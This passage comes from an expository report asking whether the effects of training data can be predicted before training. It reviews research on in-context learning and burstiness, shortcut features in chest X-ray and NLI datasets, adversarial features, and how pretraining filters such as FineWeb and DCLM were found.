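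Even the direction of an effect can depend on the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads form more slowly when sequences are longer. Aoyama and colleagues, who trained on English text, found that longer passages made the heads appear after fewer updates, though not after fewer tokens. They explain a similar conflict with another study by noting that a longer passage of real text gives the model more tokens per update and contains more repeated pairs. These advantages seem to outweigh the difficulty of finding the right earlier token among more candidates.

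*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) builds many rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes into its artificial training data from the start. It summarizes earlier work as finding that, without these properties, in-context learning appears after much more training or not at all.

### Using the findings on new data

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, used the Omniglot findings to design training data for a model meant to describe an unfamiliar action in a video after receiving a few similar clips with descriptions. To make the data bursty, they accompanied each clip with 16 others, half showing the same type of action and half involving the same type of object. They also included many rare actions and kept the varied wording of the original descriptions.

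After training on data with these properties, the model's descriptions improved as it received more example clips, even for actions left out of training, whereas two other models trained on far more data did not improve. When the researchers chose the accompanying clips at random, the benefit stopped growing after about four examples. Training on only the 100 most common actions also hurt performance considerably, and standardizing the wording hurt it less. Using a list of data properties from experiments on handwritten characters, the researchers had correctly predicted what would help with video. However, the system contained a language model already pretrained on text, so the properties may have extended an existing ability to video instead of creating a new one.

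Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, provide a harder test of whether burstiness predicts in-context learning. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on the same documents, varying only how they combined them into passages of 2,048 tokens. They measured burstiness by the Zipf exponent of word frequencies within a passage, where a lower exponent means burstier text. With randomly combined documents, the exponent was 2.122 and average accuracy on seven in-context classification tasks was 63.5%. Combining similar documents lowered the exponent to 2.107 and raised accuracy to 70.9%.

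Burstiness seems to predict the results so far, but it does not predict the difference between two other models, which both had an exponent of 2.119 but reached accuracies of 65.0% and 70.5%. The more accurate model used only earlier tokens from the same document for each prediction, while the other also used tokens from unrelated documents in the passage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that combining similar documents may have helped by reducing distraction from unrelated text, with higher burstiness as a side effect.

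### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Much of the concern about predicting abilities comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

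Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is *p*^10. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The score seems to jump, although the model's accuracy on each token has improved steadily. Where this explains a sudden gain in ability, forecasters can extrapolate per-token accuracy instead.

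The dispute is about what happens as models grow, but the Omniglot experiments compared networks of the same size trained on different data, and the choice of score can't explain why some learned in context and others didn't. That choice can still affect how strong an ability looks. The networks trained with α = 1 did well when the researchers compared only the two labels in the test sequence, but less well when the researchers considered all possible labels, because these networks often gave a label from outside the sequence.

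Some of the abrupt changes also appear with smoother measures. Raventós and colleagues measured squared differences between predictions, which change gradually. At their threshold, more data starts to push the network in the opposite direction, and stretching or compressing the scale wouldn't remove that reversal. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the average rank of the correct token in the model's list of predictions, which would reflect even a rise from last place to second. This average improved abruptly at about the time induction heads formed. Accuracy, which counts only first place, also jumped, but slightly later.

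### Facts and how often they appear

Recall of facts depends on how often the training data mentions them, a statistic that is much easier to guess. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, accuracy rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to above 55% on those with around 10,000. Since frequently mentioned facts might be easier for other reasons, the researchers also trained a model without the relevant documents for some of the questions, and it did worse on those questions.

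Before anyone trained a language model, a researcher could have predicted that models would recall a fact more accurately when more training documents mention it. Counting those documents in a new corpus also takes far less computation than training on it. But to turn the count into an expected accuracy, she needs a curve already measured on trained models. That curve changes with model size, since larger models recall more facts at the same frequency.

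How a developer arranges the training documents also affects how much a model recalls, even when the number of mentions of each fact stays the same. Zhao and colleagues trained all their models on the same documents. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the model trained on randomly combined documents answered 8.0% of factual questions correctly, while the one that processed each document separately answered 11.0%.

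### Reasoning habits from pretraining

Some effects of pretraining data become visible only in a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn rewards more likely. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models, which had only been through pretraining, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved far more than the one from Meta's Llama family.

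The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and reasoning backward from the target. Qwen did these things before reinforcement learning, while Llama rarely did. If a model almost never checks its work, reinforcement learning has few successful examples of checking to reward.

To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama on a small number of solutions that showed the habits. The model then improved substantially with reinforcement learning, even when those solutions reached wrong answers. Further pretraining on mathematical text rich in the same habits also helped. These interventions are good evidence that the habits caused the difference.

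Gandhi and colleagues identified the habits only after the two models had responded differently to reinforcement learning. A developer can now look for the habits in a base model's answers and estimate how much the model will gain from reinforcement learning on a similar puzzle. This could save her a training run, but she needs a pretrained model to examine. Predicting the habits from the pretraining text would be harder. Neither company has published its pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether Qwen's contained more examples of the habits. The useful habits probably also vary by task, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open which ones matter for programming, games or creative writing.

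## Why are shortcuts in a dataset usually found after training?

Researchers usually find shortcut features only after training, as they did the reasoning habits that distinguish Qwen from Llama. A shortcut feature is a cue that works in the training data but fails in other cases where the intended rule still holds. Both the cue and its link to the label are in the training set, so in principle a researcher could find them before training.

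### A sticker that predicts hatching

Suppose a farm has records of 1,000 eggs. The 500 kept at the right temperature all hatched, while the 250 kept too cold and the 250 kept too warm all failed. Someone also put stickers on eggs that looked promising. Of the eggs that hatched, 90% have a sticker, and so do 10% of those that failed. The farm wants a network to learn the temperature rule, which is always right. Predicting from the sticker is right only 90% of the time, but it is easier to learn because the network only has to check whether there is a sticker, while the temperature rule needs two cutoffs.

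Let *y* be +1 for an egg that hatched and −1 for one that failed. Let *s* be +1 with a sticker and −1 without, and let *t* be −1, 0 or +1 for too cold, right or too warm. The simplest learner multiplies *s* and *t* by a weight each, both starting at zero, and adds the results. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of *y* times the input:

sticker: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

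temperature: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1)(−1) + 0.25 × (−1)(+1) = 0

Training immediately puts weight on the sticker but none on temperature, because the effects of the cold eggs and the warm eggs cancel out. A neural network can represent the temperature rule by combining neurons that respond to cold with neurons that respond to warmth, but learning that combination takes many steps.

By then, using the sticker may have cut the network's loss by more than half. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 per egg, while a network that gives 90% probability to the outcome the sticker indicates has a loss of about 0.33. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 100 eggs with misleading stickers. The network could remove it by learning the temperature rule, or by memorizing those 100 eggs from other details in their records.

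| What the network learned | Accuracy on the training eggs | On new eggs from the same farm | On eggs from a farm that places stickers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sticker | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| The sticker and the 100 exceptions | 100% | about 90% | about 50% |
| The temperature rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rules in the last two rows can have equally low training loss, and nothing in the loss indicates that the farm wanted the temperature rule. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

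If the sticker had been right every time, all three networks would also have scored 100% on new eggs from the same farm. Researchers normally take test examples from the same source as the training examples, so a shortcut works on both. They see the failure only when they try the network on data from somewhere else, and by then they have already trained it.

In a popular story that illustrates the same point, an army's tank detector learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Yudkowsky retells the story in *Magical Categories* but writes that he never found an original source, so it can't count as evidence.

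### Why the easier cue can win

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison with real networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed for a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. By this measure, the sticker needs one piece and the temperature rule needs two.

Each of their artificial examples contained 50 numbers. A single cutoff on one of the numbers classified only 95% of the examples correctly. Each of the other 49 could classify every example correctly, but this took six cutoffs. The trained networks reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. With the simple number removed, the same kinds of network learned the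 harder features and reached 100%. So they could learn a better rule, but didn't when an easier cue was available. The networks trained with the simple number were at least 98% accurate on the training examples, which suggests that they had memorized most of the exceptions, like the network in the second row of the table.

This tendency to learn simple features at the expense of complex ones is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer. In the proof, two cues each predict the label perfectly. One needs a single cutoff, and the other has a middle band like the egg temperatures. Training puts nearly all the weight on the single-cutoff cue. The bias also appeared with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach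 95.4% accuracy from the vehicle alone.

### Hospitals as a cue for disease

The hospital an X-ray comes from can also act as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a health care network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a neural network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

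A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Recognizing the hospital helps only when the test includes both Mount Sinai and the NIH, so much of the high combined score probably came from recognizing the hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia,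 but the experiment is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the networks to use the hospital as a cue.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token wouldn't have removed the shortcut.

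COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger cue. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee assembled data the way several earlier teams had, taking 408 positive X-rays from a collection of journal figures and web images and over 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The trained networks did well on held-back X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

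DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to find out which cues the networks used. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray in one pair, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a millionfold, far more than after swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

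Even testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in similar ways in the American and Spanish data. A network that relied on positioning could keep some of its accuracy on both datasets without detecting disease.

### Audits before training

Someone could have found the main cue in the pneumonia data, the hospital each X-ray came from, with simple arithmetic. Of the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, 91% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without came from the NIH. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they did this on their test set, but they added the check only after external reviewers had seen the analysis.

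Finding the COVID-19 cue didn't even require arithmetic, since every positive X-ray came from one collection and every negative one from another. The same was true of the Spanish data, which DeGrave and colleagues had expected to be safer because both collections came from one region. Networks trained on it also did poorly on data from elsewhere. Counting the images from each source can reveal that such a shortcut is available, but not whether a network will use it, because when source and disease coincide perfectly, a network could also tell the two collections apart by signs of the disease.

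Other cues can't be found from a table of labels alone. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and one kind stored its images with the colors inverted. Pneumonia rates also differed between the two groups of patients. Zech and colleagues noticed the scanner difference only when they looked through the images by hand, which they could have done before training. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes networks that detect a collapsed lung partly from the drain doctors insert to treat it. A radiologist could predict this shortcut without any data, but a program can't count the drains unless somebody has marked them.

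Researchers have built tools for such checks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that computes statistics for a large collection of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review. Another approach uses networks that each detect one possible shortcut. If a network that detects image sharpness can separate positive from negative cases, a model could use sharpness as a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies this method and reports that sharpness and contrast are both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 dataset, but that neither is in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These checks can still miss shortcuts that nobody thought to look for.

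Text datasets can be audited more generally by hiding part of the input that the task requires. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read picture captions and wrote a sentence of each kind for every caption. The right answer should depend on both sentences.

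In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35%. Workers had often written false sentences by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", and true ones by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Half of the second sentences with at least 12 tokens were of the kind that might or might not be true. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true sentence mentioned "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were strong cues for that label.

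Gururangan and colleagues tested three full models on SNLI. The best one correctly labeled 93.4% of the examples that the one-sentence classifier had labeled correctly, and 72.7% of those it had mislabeled. The mislabeled examples may be harder for other reasons, but the gap suggests that the full models relied heavily on the same cues as the classifier.

This audit needed only the dataset and a classifier that takes little compute to train, so researchers could have run it when SNLI was released in 2015. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, Lai and Hockenmaier had already shown in 2014 that negation and word overlap predicted the labels in an earlier inference dataset. At least for cues this simple, then, discovery comes late partly because researchers don't customarily audit datasets before training models on them.

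Removing the cues is harder than finding them. If a researcher deletes every false sentence that contains "no", the word occurs mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only one of the two sentences also do well on data from language models, and that a classifier trained on one model's sentences works better on another model's sentences than on SNLI. The models' sentences seem to share patterns that differ somewhat from those in the crowd workers' sentences.

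The cues in SNLI still affect recent work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples a one-sentence model can already solve. That model was most confident on false sentences, and its strongest cues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". A simple classifier using little more than single words and negation could predict with over 78% accuracy whether the model would be confident. The training method raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. If it made the full model less dependent on the cues, as the researchers argue, the ordinary test score was a poor measure of that dependence.

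### Predicting which cue a network will use

An audit produces a list of available cues, and simplicity bias is a reason to expect a network to rely mainly on the simplest. Shah and colleagues suggest that the cues behind many real failures are simple. For instance, a left-right marker has much the same shape on every X-ray from a hospital, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient.

But real cues are difficult to rank by simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. They say this is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets, where researchers could say what the features were. Shah and colleagues knew the number of cutoffs for each feature because they chose it, but researchers can't look up that number for a blurred patch in a lung.

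Fitting a very simple model avoids some of this difficulty. If a classifier that only counts words and word pairs can learn a cue, the cue is simple in a practical sense, and a larger network is likely to learn it too. For SNLI, the one-sentence classifier revealed the cues and gave good reason to predict that full models would use them. The method is less useful for cues that only a large network can detect. Balancing the data also has limits. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a bias toward simplicity can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcuts, because one group's examples may be more complex for the network than another's.

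### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful cues are invisible to a person looking through the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it, although a person sees no difference. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

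average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0.

A feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change an adversary could make to each image. A useful feature that is not robust can still lower the training loss, because the loss depends only on how well features predict the label.

To test whether natural images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then picked a different class for each training image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the image to that class, and relabeled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like clear photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

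With randomly chosen new classes, the second network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a stricter version, every image from one class received the same new label, so the features a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, which means it had learned real features of cats, for example, from pictures that looked like dogs.

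Some patterns in images help a network predict the right label on new photographs from the same source, so ordinary tests don't reveal a problem. They become shortcuts when somebody changes the pixels in a way that alters the network's answer, even though the picture still shows, for example, a dog. People could not have found these patterns by looking at the images, and Ilyas and colleagues needed a trained network to isolate them.

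Later work disputes what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are closely tied to features people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that networks should learn good general representations from them alone if they are as useful as natural features.

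Some of these misclassifications may come from the trained network rather than from features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates input changes that exploit predictive patterns from those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, citing an example by Nakkiran. Even a thorough audit of the dataset can't find this kind of blind spot, because it is in the network's weights.

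## How were the best filters for pretraining text found?

Developers of language models also judge their data mainly by training models on it. Much of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored snapshots of the web since 2007. Much of the archive consists of menus, advertisements, gibberish and duplicate pages, so developers discard most of its text before pretraining. The rules for what to keep are called filters, and developers found the best published ones through hundreds of training runs. If nobody could have found these filters any other way, they would be good evidence for the disputed fourth premise, that some relevant facts about data show up only in training.

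### From web pages to a training set

FineWeb, the web collection that the talkie team used for its modern model, is unusually well documented. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building it from 96 snapshots of the web in five steps.

1. **Extraction.** A program takes the main text out of each page and drops menus and other boilerplate.
2. **Language detection.** A small classifier keeps the pages that are probably in English.
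3. **Heuristic filters.** Simple rules remove adult sites, very repetitive pages and other likely junk. About 36 trillion tokens remained after this step.
4. **Deduplication.** A program finds near copies and keeps one of each, which left 20 trillion tokens.
5. **More heuristic filters.** Further rules, such as dropping pages with "lorem ipsum" filler text, left 15 trillion.

Comparing every pair of pages for deduplication would take far too long. Instead, the program computes 112 numbers from each page's five-word sequences and puts them in 14 groups of eight. Two pages with similarity *s* agree on any one number with probability *s*, and the program treats them as copies if they agree on a whole group. The probability of this is

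1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14,

which is 77% for pages that are 75% similar and 98.8% for pages that are 85% similar.

Penedo and colleagues tested a step by training models with 1.71 billion weights that differed only in their data, then comparing average scores on eight benchmarks. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting weights, to reduce the effect of luck. Most tests of filters used 28 billion tokens per model, and some tests of deduplication used 350 billion.

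### Deduplication that made old data worse

Researchers had good reason to expect thorough deduplication to help. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found a cluster of 250,933 near copies in C4, a popular web dataset. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) pointed out that deduplicating each source separately misses copies shared between sources.

Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated all 96 snapshots together. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backward, removing any page that had a copy in a newer one. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them scored little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset.

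To find out why, they examined a snapshot from late 2013, from which the procedure had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens it had kept. They then deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained another model on those. The model trained on the removed text did better. The researchers looked at both sets and saw more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted passages in the kept text. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on text from this set matched RefinedWeb's scores.

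A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. If a page from 2013 was still there years later, the procedure deleted the old copy in favor of a newer one, so the text left over from 2013 came from pages that had vanished. The number of copies across snapshots would then be a rough sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the method to other languages, gives this idea some support. It deduplicated each language as a whole but recorded how many copies each document had, and used those counts to decide which documents to repeat in training. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement.

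RefinedWeb had avoided full deduplication by accident. Its developers lacked the computing power to deduplicate the whole crawl at once, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). They split it into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately, so copies in different parts could survive.

Without training a model, Penedo and colleagues estimated how common duplicates would be in samples of different sizes. They simulated random samples from 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. Only about 13% of the documents in a sample of 28 billion tokens would have another copy in the sample, compared with about 83% in a sample of 350 billion. Their smaller test runs would therefore have shown little of the effect of duplicates.

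### Choosing a quality classifier

Heuristic filters and deduplication remove obvious junk, and many developers then use a classifier to pick the best of the remaining pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of picking these pages. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion weights on the pages each method selected, then scored the models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

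| Method | Documents it keeps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | All that pass the earlier steps | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Those that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | Those whose content differs from that of others | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | Those whose numerical summaries resemble good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Those that a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
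| Perplexity | Those that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-*k* average | Those where the right word is usually among a small model's best guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | Those whose words and word pairs resemble good examples | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, is one of the simplest methods in the table. Its lead over the next two may be luck, because Li and colleagues treat a one-point difference between two deduplication methods at this scale as normal variation. The choice of good examples for fastText made a larger difference. In models with 6.9 billion weights, using Wikipedia as the example of good text gave a score of 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit gave 37.5. The best score, 41.0, came from combining a dataset of instructions and answers with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable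 Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that most of these examples are questions and answers rather than encyclopedic prose. Loosening the cutoff from the top 10% of documents to the top 20% lowered the score to 38.7.

A 7-billion-weight model trained mainly on the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much training computation.

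Li and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize useful training text. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three judges per document. The instructions pointed them to the tasks the models would be tested on. The researchers then checked whether filters that agreed more with these judgments produced better models, and found no apparent relationship on most tasks. AskLLM agreed best with the human majority, with an AUC of about 0.82, but the model trained on text it selected scored only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText classifiers both had an AUC of about 0.73, and several models trained on fastText selections scored above 31. Li and colleagues suggest that people may pick too narrow a range of text.

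This is good evidence that experts can't judge a filter by reading documents one at a time. It's weaker evidence that they couldn't assemble a good dataset, because nobody trained a model on documents that people had picked. The documents had already passed the heuristic filters and deduplication, so the judges were comparing mostly acceptable pages. People may still be able to spot obvious junk like the text left over from 2013.

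### What later developers kept

Quality classifiers have remained in use. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 took its web text from DCLM-Baseline, and *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the same fastText classifier alongside one of its own. *Olmo 3* (2025) also uses a fastText quality classifier, but with graded levels instead of a single cutoff. Its developers sorted the web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels, so that they could adjust the share of each of the 480 groups.

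Using a language model to label examples for a filter has also spread. Penedo and colleagues used a Llama model to grade 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a lightweight classifier on the grades and used it to select the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes models for Portuguese, reports a similar procedure with a Qwen model and 700,000 documents.

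Heuristic filters have held up less well. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes an Nvidia dataset, reports that a standard set of these filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality. This is a serious loss for developers who need many unique tokens for a long training run such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens.

Developers deduplicate pretraining text in different ways. The Tucano developers deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, following FineWeb, but deduplicated existing datasets together because they expected a lot of overlap. FineWeb2's developers deduplicated globally and then repeated some documents. Li and colleagues had found that global deduplication would remove 85% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline, but the duplicates didn't seem to harm the models. They couldn't tell whether small numbers of copies are harmless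 or whether removing them also removes good pages.

### Does code improve reasoning?

Developers include code in pretraining data even for models that aren't meant for programming, partly because many believe it improves reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested this by training six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. The model with 25% code did best on reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the one with none, while the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower. (All score changes here are relative.) Scores on world knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%. Training first on half code and half text, then mostly on text, improved reasoning more, by 8.2%.

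Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found a more mixed pattern in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). They varied the share of code, once with the total amount of data fixed and once with the amount of ordinary text fixed. More code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into formal notation, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or facts.

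In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Aryabumi and colleagues. They counted only standalone programs as code, and all their datasets included pages that mix code with explanation. Their model trained with code scored on average 14.38% lower on mathematics than the one trained without it. The difference was mostly on hard problems, while scores on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, hardly changed. They point out that Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web formatting languages such as HTML as code, and suggest that clearly structured text, rather than code itself, produced the earlier gains.

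When the researchers removed the code, they replaced it with more of everything else, including mathematics, so some of the better performance without code may come from the additional mathematics.

Other work suggests that no single share of code is best in all cases. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) analyzes existing models and estimates that 15% to 25% code is best for language tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that the effect of code differs even between similar benchmarks and sometimes reverses as models get larger. Aryabumi and colleagues, quoted by VentureBeat, had expected their findings to hold for larger models because the results were consistent from 470 million to 2.8 billion weights.

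We therefore have to specify what counts as code, which text it replaces, which test measures reasoning and how large the model is before asking whether someone could deduce the effect of code on reasoning. Two studies with opposite results may both be correct because they address different questions.

### What the trials cost

The 416 baseline experiments that Li and colleagues report probably used at least a substantial fraction of the computation of their final run, and possibly several times as much. Each experiment took between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 1.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations, depending on model size and the amount of data. If all 416 had used the setting with 1.4 billion weights, the total would be about 10²³. The final run, with about 7 billion weights and 2.6 trillion tokens, took about 1.1 × 10²³ by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Just the six runs that compared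 good examples and cutoffs for fastText took about a third as many operations as the final run.

But the trials took little compute compared with training the largest models that can use their results. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models in about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. At the speed of Li and colleagues' runs, this is also around 10²³ operations. FineWeb is large enough to train a model with 500 billion weights. Training one on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the trials would add only about 0.3% to that. Later developers can also reuse the results without repeating the trials, as OLMo 2's did with DCLM-Baseline.

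Studying the effects of code took a lot of compute for such small models. Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models, and a standard run took 4,736 chip-hours for the smaller size and 13,824 for the larger one. Petty and colleagues estimate that repeating their pretraining would take 750 days on a single specialized chip.

### Could anyone have deduced the filters?

Developers who found a filter by trial may never have tried to deduce it, so their use of trials doesn't show that deduction was impossible. Penedo and colleagues describe their approach as primarily empirical, and neither they nor Li and colleagues report a serious attempt to calculate the results beforehand. When trials add less than 1% to the cost of a large model, developers have little reason to look for a derivation that may not exist.

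The explanation for the deduplication result doesn't show how much deduplication was best, even though the result looks easy to deduce in hindsight. Anyone who knew that good pages tend to stay online, and that the procedure worked backward from the newest snapshot, could have suspected that the pages left over from 2013 would be poor. That was a reason to look at those pages before training on them, and reading a hundred would have quickly confirmed the suspicion. But before the experiment, there was also a good argument for deduplication, since repeated text uses up training time and encourages memorization. To decide between the two arguments, a researcher needs to know how large each effect is, and the explanation doesn't provide that.

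It seems natural that text in the form of questions and answers would help a model answer test questions, and Li and colleagues evidently thought it plausible enough to try. But it would have been just as natural to expect Wikipedia to help with factual questions, or well-linked pages to be better than average. Such explanations would have been enough only if they could have ranked the options before anyone saw the scores. The experiment with human judges came closest to testing this, and the judges' opinions were a poor guide. But they judged single documents by eye and were not asked to calculate anything from the whole dataset, so the failure of their expert intuition is only weak evidence that a calculation would also fail.

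The trial results partly reflected the choice of benchmarks. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. These gains are less surprising given that the Llama model had graded pages by their usefulness for teaching schoolchildren. The same filter made models worse at predicting some other kinds of text. Perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average loss, rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts, although it fell from 12.2 to 10.2 on academic papers. A developer who had read the tests and the grading instructions could have predicted much of this pattern.

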